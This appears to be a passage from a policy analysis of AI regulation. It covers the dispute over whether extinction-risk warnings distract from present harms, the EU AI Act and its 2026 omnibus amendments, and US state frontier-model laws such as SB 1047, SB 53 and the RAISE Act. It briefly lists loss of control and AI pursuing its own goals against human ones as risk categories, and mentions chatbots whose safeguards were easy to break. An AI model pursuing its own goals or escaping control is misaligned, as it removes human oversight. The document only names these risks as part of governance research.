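Some companies made the same complaint. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, contrasted doomsday scenarios with immediate and tangible risks. Meta's argument was not purely about rights, since rules for frontier models would have applied to its own products, but this commercial interest does not make the argument wrong.

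Stripped down, the reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Officials and the public have a limited amount of attention.
2. Different AI risks compete for the same share of it.
3. So concern about extinction reduces action on present harms.

The first premise, that policymakers' attention is limited, is true, and the study of policy agendas starts from it. But a limit on total attention does not fix the amount that goes to AI. The Senate spent far more time on AI in 2023 than it had before, and that time came from other subjects.

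Whether AI risks compete with one another depends on the setting. The Bletchley summit had four sessions on risk and about a hundred places, so time spent on loss of control was unavailable for discrimination, whereas an executive order can be lengthened to cover both. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that one worry about AI usually strengthens another. Swoboda and colleagues agree that this is often so, because a danger as large as extinction leads people to consider the many ways it might happen. They concede that some choices involve trade-offs. Cleaning biased material out of training data, for example, may do nothing about a model that pursues the wrong goals.

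They also examine four ways in which critics say talk of extinction does harm: it attracts investment, puts executives at the centre of the debate, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for machines that do not exist. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than warnings of extinction. Executives have long been prominent in debates about their own industries, and in tobacco and energy they usually played down the danger. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would also take a considerable risk by telling legislators that its product might kill everyone.

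Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but they are fairly generous to their own side, and one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They ask critics to prove that talk of extinction caused each effect, yet they count continued attention to present harms as evidence against distraction. That attention might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

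The charge of distraction also assumes that attention turns into action. In 2023 senators from both parties introduced bills to label AI-generated material and to ban deceptive AI in political advertising, so talk of extinction had not stopped them from working on present harms. None of those bills became law, but Congress passed no law on extinction risk either, so legislators did not choose one cause over the other. The Bletchley summit is the clearest case of displacement, though its British organisers said they had left bias and misinformation to existing international and domestic processes. Trade unions and civil society groups were not persuaded, and Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reports that many called the event a "missed opportunity".

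### An experiment on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

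Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions on one theme: AI as a threat to humanity, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later versions of the experiment, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

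Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms, and found no consistent sign that people who read doomsday headlines rated those harms lower than a group that read nothing.

| Effect of reading the extinction headlines | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
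| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The significance labels are adjusted for the large number of comparisons. Only the 0.42-point fall in the second study supports the charge of distraction, and it just missed the usual significance threshold and did not recur in the larger third study. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the two kinds of harm as about equally serious if they happened.

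This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or lost jobs, but it shows little about the effect of months of coverage. The participants had also lived through 2023, so the group that read nothing had probably already seen the extinction argument. Hoes was suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that the long-term discussion was "not automatically occurring at the expense" of alertness to present problems.

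The experiment also doesn't directly test the critics' complaint, which was about governments. A survey respondent can rate both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, but a committee chair with one free morning has to choose between them. Public concern may not influence the chair anyway, since in Schiff's study Congress did not follow the public on AI ethics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A better test would compare committee calendars, staff time and grants before and after the spring of 2023.

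### Searches, grants and news coverage

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on Grunewald, who made a rough attempt at such a comparison in late 2023. People searched Google for most well-known AI ethics advocates and organisations at least as often after the spring as before. Grunewald then estimated how interest in extinction affected searches for fourteen terms, allowing for general interest in AI. A rise in that interest of one standard deviation, a measure of how much a series normally varies, went with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. For ten of the terms, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

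Critics of the industry gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Their organisations also kept their funders. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years and DAIR $1.1 million over two, which was more per year than it had given either in 2021.

Grunewald, who works in AI governance and feels closer to the safety side, calls each piece of this evidence weak. The search estimates assume that nothing else affected both kinds of interest, which is unlikely. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so awards made in August are poor evidence of a change of mood in May. The longer funding record does not show money leaving the rights coalition either, since Humanity AI's foundations promised $500 million in 2025.

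News coverage offers another check. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the harms mentioned in 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Some articles mentioned several kinds of harm.

| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs, deception and political manipulation | 50.6% |
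| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The press wrote about much besides doomsday. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13 per cent of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. But the figures pool almost three years, so they cannot show whether stories about extinction displaced others in mid-2023. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. Their model also made a fair number of mistakes, and they dropped the categories it handled worst.

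A second study by the same team, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, compared American outlets by political leaning. Right-wing outlets gave discrimination and toxic content a larger share of their coverage than left-wing outlets did, 36 per cent against 25. But counting how often a risk appears in the news can hide disagreement about what the risk is. Right-wing outlets often complained about problems such as chatbots that favoured left-wing sources, while left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. On the safety of AI systems, right-wing outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control, and left-wing outlets wrote about chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break.

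### The Senate roadmap and the end of the Biden order

Schumer's group published its conclusions in May 2024 as a "roadmap" for Senate committees. It proposed $32 billion for AI research and development and left the drafting of laws to others. Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected the responses in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. The law professor Spencer Overton counted three uses of the word "bias" in 30 pages, two of them in the appendix. The ACLU objected that the roadmap supported more spending on military and intelligence uses with almost no safeguards. AI Now's directors called the forums a "stalling tactic" that had diverted momentum for regulation into a process dominated by industry.

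These groups believed their concerns had been displaced, but most blamed technology companies and defence priorities. The complaint about "apocalyptic" risks came from Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, who wanted lighter regulation and disliked proposals for new export controls and for secrecy rules modelled on those for nuclear weapons. Chamber of Progress, the technology trade group, was pleased that the roadmap contained no "scaremongering". The roadmap suggests that extinction risk had not captured the Senate's agenda.

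Most of the bills that followed stalled, including ones on election deepfakes, high-risk AI and privacy. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) say they think the secrecy contributed, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals well enough to demand them. They had objected to the closed-door format in June 2023, and did so again in November 2026, when Democrats were about to take control of the Senate and were debating who should lead them. Their explanation is plausible but hard to test, since Congress has also held many public hearings on privacy without passing a general privacy law.

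Donald Trump revoked the Biden order when he returned to office in January 2025. In a new order (Federal Register, 2025), he told his advisers to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under the old one. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, contrasts two Senate hearings. In May 2023 senators discussed licensing and new agencies. In May 2025 they discussed how to beat China, and Altman now said that requiring approval in advance would be "disastrous". Official interest in strict rules and company support for them both faded between the hearings, but the presidency also changed hands in that time, so the companies may have been following the government.

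Biden's executive order gave both coalitions something without a vote in Congress, so Trump could also revoke it without one. The reporting duty for powerful models lost its legal basis, as did the order's instructions on discrimination. Federal agencies kept the chief AI officers Biden had introduced. The AI Safety Institute also remained, but it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more emphasis on promoting the industry.

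## The EU AI Act, fundamental rights and general-purpose models

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, was the first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses, regulates "high-risk" ones such as hiring software, and places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 contained no duties for such models. By December 2026 these duties were in force, but the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which were the core of the original proposal.

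Only the Commission can propose a law of this kind. The European Parliament and the Council of national governments then amend the proposal and have to agree on the same text. A concern that the Commission leaves out therefore needs a sponsor in Parliament or among the governments.

### Why the proposal treated AI as a product

The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, but Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it replace national rules that would divide the single market. It has long used Article 114 to regulate product safety. A manufacturer of toys or medical devices checks each product against legal requirements, usually with the help of technical standards, adds a CE mark and can then sell it in every member state. The Commission extended this system to AI and told developers to consider risks to fundamental rights as well as to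 health and safety.

The proposed AI Act classified AI systems by their use, whereas EU law regulates GM crops according to the technique used to produce them. The proposal banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. It required chatbot providers to ensure users knew they were talking to a machine, and it imposed no new rules on most other software. This scheme works only if each product has an intended purpose. A language model has no single purpose, and its developer may not know whether a customer will use it to write poems or screen job applicants.

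Timing also helps to explain the omission. OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which first showed many people what general-purpose models could do, in the last weeks of the Commission's 2020 consultation. Safety advocates' lack of access to the Commission is a weaker explanation, because Jaan Tallinn, who funds AI safety work, sat on the 52-member expert group that had advised it since 2018.

Political scientists disagree about what drove the reform as a whole. In *Risk regulation and governance of Artificial Intelligence in the EU*, Justo-Hanani (2022) used process tracing, which reconstructs a decision step by step to see which explanation fits. In the journal version, Justo-Hanani compares global economic competition, the EU's institutions and the preferences of domestic actors, and concludes that all three shaped the reform. This conclusion is plausible but leaves open whether the law would have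 looked different if any one of them had been absent. Regine Paul gives more weight to economics and presents the risk-based design as a way to build a competitive common market for AI. She worked from policy documents and interviews with policy experts, according to the University of Bergen's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU's landmark AI Act*.

### What organisations wanted in 2020

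The Commission's consultation on a White Paper setting out options for regulation drew 1,216 responses. In *AI regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) analysed 505 of them, excluding private citizens, organisations outside the EU and anonymous respondents. They averaged each organisation's answers to six questions about possible harms, such as discrimination, and to six about the importance of mandatory requirements, such as human oversight. Both scales run from 1 to 5, and the table gives the averages their statistical model predicted.

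| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer groups | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Even businesses mostly rated the requirements as important. Their support was about 4.4 in countries with the least developed commercial AI sectors and about 4.1 in those with the most developed. Technology companies supported the requirements about as much as other businesses did. They were somewhat less worried about AI, though that difference was only borderline significant.

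These scores probably understate the conflict. A company can rate "clear liability and safety rules" very important because it wants predictable rules, while a consumer group gives the same rating because it wants strict ones. The written comments were further apart. Digital Europe, a trade association, wanted to "avoid burdensome requirements", while PICUM, which defends undocumented migrants, wanted outside checks on compliance instead of self-regulation. None of the twelve questions concerned general-purpose models, and the study did not measure whether organisations got what they wanted.

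Lake (2026), in *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, looked at the position papers that organisations attached to their responses. Lake kept 326 of the 440 papers and wrote rules that matched phrases to themes such as rights, innovation and regulatory burden. About 9 per cent of sentences matched a rule. An algorithm then sorted the papers into six clusters by how much attention they gave to each theme:

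- Technical governance, the largest cluster, was concerned with standards, certification and risk assessment. It included companies, universities, NGOs and public authorities.
- The rights cluster emphasised discrimination and democratic accountability. NGOs wrote 43.5 per cent of its papers, and business organisations about 14.5 per cent.
- The industry cluster wanted proportionate, predictable rules. Companies and business associations made up about 70 per cent of it.
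- Three smaller or looser clusters concentrated on innovation, on medical and sectoral safety, and on a mixture of themes.

Lake concludes that beliefs cut across the usual division between industry and civil society. This is most true of the technical cluster, since the industry cluster consisted mostly of industry members. Lake chose the number of clusters in advance and does not claim that their members worked together. No cluster formed around catastrophic risk, but one would have been hard to detect with the list of themes used.

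### The fight over general-purpose models

General-purpose models were on the EU's agenda before ChatGPT launched. The Future of Life Institute had been urging the EU to cover them since 2021. In November 2021 Slovenia, which chaired the Council's negotiations, circulated a draft that mostly exempted them. France, which had taken over as chair, proposed regulating them in May 2022. The governments agreed a joint position on 6 December 2022, only six days after ChatGPT's launch, which is too soon for the launch to explain it. They wanted some of the high-risk requirements to apply to general-purpose systems but left the details to the Commission.

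ChatGPT then raised the stakes, and during 2023 the sides became clearer.

| Participant | Position in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Safety groups, including the Future of Life Institute | Binding duties for developers, because their customers cannot find or repair dangerous abilities |
| Rights groups, including the AI Now Institute | Binding duties for developers, because an exemption would shift responsibility to the businesses and public bodies that use the models |
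| European Parliament | Testing, documentation and risk reduction for all "foundation models" |
| France, Germany and Italy | Binding rules for applications, but codes of conduct for models, at first without penalties |
| Mistral, a French AI company | Regulate products, not the models inside them |

The safety and rights coalitions made compatible demands in Brussels while they were arguing publicly about whether extinction risk was a distraction. In April 2023, AI Now published a brief, supported by more than 50 experts, against exempting general-purpose models from the AI Act. Parliament adopted its position on the Act in June by 499 votes to 28. Tallberg and colleagues note that about 150 executives responded with an open letter calling for laxer rules and warning that Europe would otherwise miss its chance to return to the technological forefront.

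The dispute nearly ended the negotiations in November, within weeks of the Bletchley summit, when France, Germany and Italy circulated their joint paper. France had helped to put these models into the draft law eighteen months earlier. Since then, Mistral had been founded in Paris, with the former digital minister Cédric O as an adviser, and Germany had a similar company, Aleph Alpha. France's change of position looks like evidence that commercial interests mattered, although France was chairing the Council when it helped to add the models, and the chair is supposed to seek compromise and may propose rules it would not choose for itself. Italy had no comparable company to protect, so its position needs another explanation, such as a general worry about competitiveness.

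Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 with two tiers of duties. All developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Most must also write technical documentation, though many open models are exempt. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

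The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, just over the threshold. Mistral's public models were then far below it, so the company avoided the stricter tier for the time being, although it had failed to keep general-purpose models out of the law.

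The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It resembles the incompletely theorized agreement that Stix and Maas had proposed. Both coalitions could accept the definition, but it postponed the choice between their priorities.

### Which concerns became law

Lake compared the 2020 White Paper with the final act and found that regulatory design, supervision and prohibitions took up a larger share of the later text, while innovation, liability, general discussion of risk and broad statements about society took up less. Lake attributes this shift to "institutional filtering": a law has to specify who must do what and who checks compliance, so demands already in that form are the most likely to survive.

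Lake compared each cluster with the White Paper and the act using cosine similarity, which is highest when two texts cover themes in the same proportions. In an invented example with two themes, a group makes 4 statements about rights and 3 about administration, and an early policy paper contains 3 about rights and 4 about administration. Their similarity is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, where each 5 is the square root of 3² + 4². If the final law contains 5 statements about rights and 12 about administration, the group's similarity to it is (4 × 5 + 3 × 12) ÷ (5 × 13) = 0.86. All six clusters were less similar to the act than to the White Paper. The drop was smallest for the technical governance cluster, larger for the rights cluster, and largest for the innovation and industry clusters.

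This is only limited evidence against the idea that companies simply wrote the law. The measure mainly records what a group talked about, so an organisation that objects to strict supervision can score as highly as one that demands it. Any law will also contain more about administration than a White Paper does, regardless of who lobbied for it. Comparing the 2021 proposal with the final act would be a fairer test, since both are legal texts. Lake acknowledges that the thesis cannot show why particular beliefs survived.

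Facial recognition shows how a demand specific enough to enforce can become law. In 2020 PICUM complained about AI that breached fundamental rights in policing and immigration control. Nobody can enforce a general law against AI that breaches rights, but campaigners also made a narrower demand, to ban biometric surveillance in public places. The final article prohibits police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public spaces. It specifies an actor, an action and a place, much as the American city bans did. Parliament had wanted a complete ban, but governments secured exceptions for finding certain victims and suspects and for preventing attacks, which usually require prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

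Parliament also secured an article requiring fundamental rights impact assessments. Public bodies and some companies, such as those using AI to price life insurance, must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they use it.

The act contains no article on compensation for people harmed by AI. The consultation had covered the issue, and the trade association CCIA Europe had warned that strict liability would have "a chilling effect on innovation". In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove their case in court. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised general law on defective products covers software, but it deals with injury and damage to property or data and gives no remedy for discrimination.

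The demand for liability rules failed because the Commission had put it in a separate bill, which lacked enough support and which governments and Parliament could drop without losing the AI Act. Filtering by legal form explains this failure poorly, because liability rules are enforceable duties and the Commission had a complete draft. It better explains what happened to broad appeals to trust or the good of society, which are too vague for a court or regulator to apply.

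### The code of practice and the standards bodies

The act left many details to people outside the legislature. For general-purpose models, independent experts drafted a code of practice under the Commission's AI Office, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Yoshua Bengio chaired a working group. The Commission published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

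The code of practice requires developers always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include discrimination. Developers must consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but rights groups objected during the drafting that this made such risks close to optional. The 2023 definition of systemic risk served both coalitions, but the code's list mostly reflects the safety coalition's priorities. Bengio's role may have contributed to this, but the code also had to describe dangers specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can discriminate.

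Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the act. Signing does not guarantee compliance with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, points out that only harmonised standards, which the EU formally recognises, create a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

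Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, work out the details of the act's requirements for high-risk systems. For instance, the act requires a hiring program to be suitably accurate and its developer to check the training data for bias. A standard can specify how to measure accuracy and which checks are enough, and these details may affect job applicants more than the act's own wording. Companies can pay engineers to attend committee meetings for years, but few civil liberties groups can, so standard-setting tends to favour industry.

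The standards bodies' delays had the largest effect. The Commission asked them in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, when the rest were still in preparation.

### The digital omnibus

In July 2025 executives of several dozen European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend much of the act for two years. The Commission at first refused, but on 19 November it published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the digital omnibus on AI, which would postpone the high-risk rules. Civil society groups opposed it as a retreat from rights the EU had only just adopted. Supporters could answer that companies had no standards to follow, without claiming that discrimination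 by hiring software was unimportant.

The European Parliament adopted its amendments in March 2026, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators missed their late-April target for a deal because they disagreed over products that already had their own safety laws. They reached a deal in May. It removed overlapping rules for machinery, and Parliament approved it in a final vote on 16 June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved the text on 29 June.

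The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for its changes to the AI Act. It narrows the definition of a safety component, so fewer AI features in ordinary products count as high-risk. Employers must take measures to help staff who work with AI learn about it, but they no longer have to ensure that those staff understand it well enough. More developers may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

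Not every change weakened the act. The Commission had proposed ending the registration duty for developers who decide that their product falls outside the high-risk category, but Parliament and the Council kept the duty in a simpler form. They also gave the AI Office sole authority over many systems built on a model from the same developer or another company in its group. The Council of the EU (2026) text lets the office demand information, inspect premises and impose fines when it supervises these systems.

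The largest addition was a ban that the Commission had not proposed. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced sexualised images of real women and of children. The scandal had obvious victims and a clear cause, and a bill to amend the AI Act was already before Parliament. The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A law against a few websites would not have covered general image generators, so the ban applies to a developer if the system is intended to produce such material, or if it foreseeably and repeatedly does so because the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. Legislators also excluded cartoonish images and specified which parts of the body count. Filtering by legal form does not have to take years when an event has made the need for a rule clear and a suitable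 bill is already under consideration.

Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that Brussels only bought time. That is a fair description for a company that will eventually have to comply, but the delay itself matters to people subject to automated decisions. According to the Council of the EU text, once one unit of a high-risk system is lawfully on the market before the deadline, others of the same type can generally remain on sale without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. A later deadline therefore allows more systems to benefit from this exemption.

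The following dates come from European Parliament Research and the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

| Date | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions, including the one on real-time identification by police |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models |
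| 2 December 2026 | The ban on intimate images and child abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Under the 2024 timetable, the high-risk rules for hiring and credit scoring would have applied from August 2026. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) instead reported that month on the start of enforcement and new transparency rules. Developers of general-purpose models now face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The high-risk rules had been on the agenda longer, but they depend on standards for many different products, whereas a few large developers could start from a single code. The order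 in which the rules took effect is therefore poor evidence that legislators cared more about catastrophic risk than about discrimination.

The argument over rights has meanwhile moved to data protection law. On 21 October 2026, national governments agreed their position on a second omnibus, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification of rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity. The German digital rights site netzpolitik.org objects in Tomas Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) ("More AI training, less data protection") that the omnibus would weaken privacy and open personal data to AI training. Parliament must also agree to the proposal.

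## State frontier-model laws and the fight over federal preemption

Congress has passed no equivalent of the EU AI Act, so campaigners who wanted binding rules for frontier models turned to state legislatures, where some legislators were ready to act and a single law could bind the largest developers. The companies and investors who opposed those rules asked Congress to override them, much as tobacco companies had asked states to override city councils. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier-model laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a market-oriented think tank. Congress had not overridden any of them.

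### California's vetoed bill

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon the model had helped make, or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

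Two of the bill's three sponsors, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth-led group Encode, belonged to the safety coalition. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. To win votes, Wiener dropped a proposed state regulator and criminal penalties for false statements, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred.

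The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and eight of California's Democratic members of Congress joined the companies in asking Newsom to veto it. He did so on 29 September, arguing that a small model making sensitive decisions could be more dangerous than a very large one doing routine work, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also had good reason to avoid a fight with an industry that pays a lot of tax in California, and it is unclear which consideration mattered more. He asked a group of academics to suggest another approach, and their June 2025 report recommended making companies disclose more about their safety practices.

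### What the later laws gave up

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating a rewrite that brought it close to California's law.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, as rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those training a model that costs over $100 million | Those with yearly revenue over $500 million | Those that have spent over $100 million on training computation | Those with yearly revenue over $500 million |
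| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10 per cent of the model's training computation cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

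All four versions used a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. It has no general duty of care, no shutdown requirement and no outside audits, although a July 2025 draft would have required audits from 2030. The RAISE Act lost its ban on releasing dangerous models, and its maximum fines fell by 90%.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, but OpenAI and Meta resisted it less than they had resisted SB 1047. The leading companies already published safety frameworks, so SB 53 required much less of them than SB 1047 would have, but it added a penalty for violating those frameworks.

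The safety coalition kept its definition of the problem, catastrophic harm from the largest models, but gave up most of its preferred remedies. It could still pursue them in other states, and some reappeared there. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, describes a 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits.

### Why safety and rights groups worked apart

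In 2024 many rights groups in California were working to pass their own bill, AB 2930, which would have required companies to test automated decision tools for discrimination. It failed at the end of August, the same week SB 1047 passed. That May, Colorado had enacted a law against discrimination by high-risk AI systems. Both measures dealt with employers, landlords and software suppliers, most of which a frontier-model law would not have covered.

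Some people in or near the rights coalition also disliked what SB 1047 did cover. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, complained that it focused on hypothetical extinction risks and largely ignored demonstrated ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. This was the same distraction argument made in 2023. Mozilla worried about the bill's effect on open models.

The two coalitions were never completely separate. SB 1047's third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on economic inequality, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. But the coalitions had little reason to spend their limited time on each other's bills until federal preemption threatened all of them.

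### What state AI committees wrote about

Frontier laws were also unusual among the states. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports. They scored each report's coverage of AI's benefits and risks separately in nine areas, such as health and education, giving 0 points for no mention, 1 for a brief mention and 2 for a substantive discussion.

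The 18 reports gave more attention to benefits than to risks, and this tendency was statistically significant across areas and states. An area could score at most 36 on each. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. No report mentioned any risk in agriculture.

The researchers also compared the risks in the reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue drawn from 65 documents, mostly academic.

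| Risk | Committee reports that mention it | Repository documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 61% | 70% |
| Misinformation | 44% | 46% |
| Over-reliance on AI | 27% | 32% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 13% | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

The comparison is lopsided, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge, because the repository includes only documents written to classify risks, while many committees had instructions to look for economic growth or better public services. Most of the reports date from 2025 or earlier. California's 2023 report predates both SB 1047 and the academics' report that followed the veto. The sample does not include New York.

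Even so, the study supports a coalition explanation of the frontier-model laws. State officials asked to consider AI in general wrote about bias and misinformation, but almost never about loss of control. Particular legislators and organised sponsors put catastrophic risk on the agenda in California and New York.

### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill. FPF notes that it would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, while allowing laws that made AI easier to use. Using a budget bill was attractive because it can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of 100 votes. Budget bills have to concern money, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied the moratorium to federal broadband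 grants.

The moratorium was so broad that very different groups had the same reason to oppose it. Safety groups would have lost the bills then moving through California and New York, and rights groups would have lost Colorado's law and limits on automated decisions. Child-safety campaigners feared losing laws on chatbots, and musicians feared losing a Tennessee law against AI imitations of their voices. Forty state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley also objected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the moratorium too blunt.

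Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it after his compromise collapsed, and many of the 99 still wanted some kind of preemption. Some members of the alliance probably mattered more than others. The whole budget bill passed the Senate 51–50, with every Democrat opposed and the vice-president breaking the tie, so the moratorium depended on a few Republicans. Republican governors and right-wing populists were better placed to influence those Republicans than safety researchers or civil rights lawyers were. The alliance's members agreed that states should keep their powers but disagreed about what to use them for.

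### An executive order and a White House framework

Republicans tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating new language. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but dropped the idea in December.

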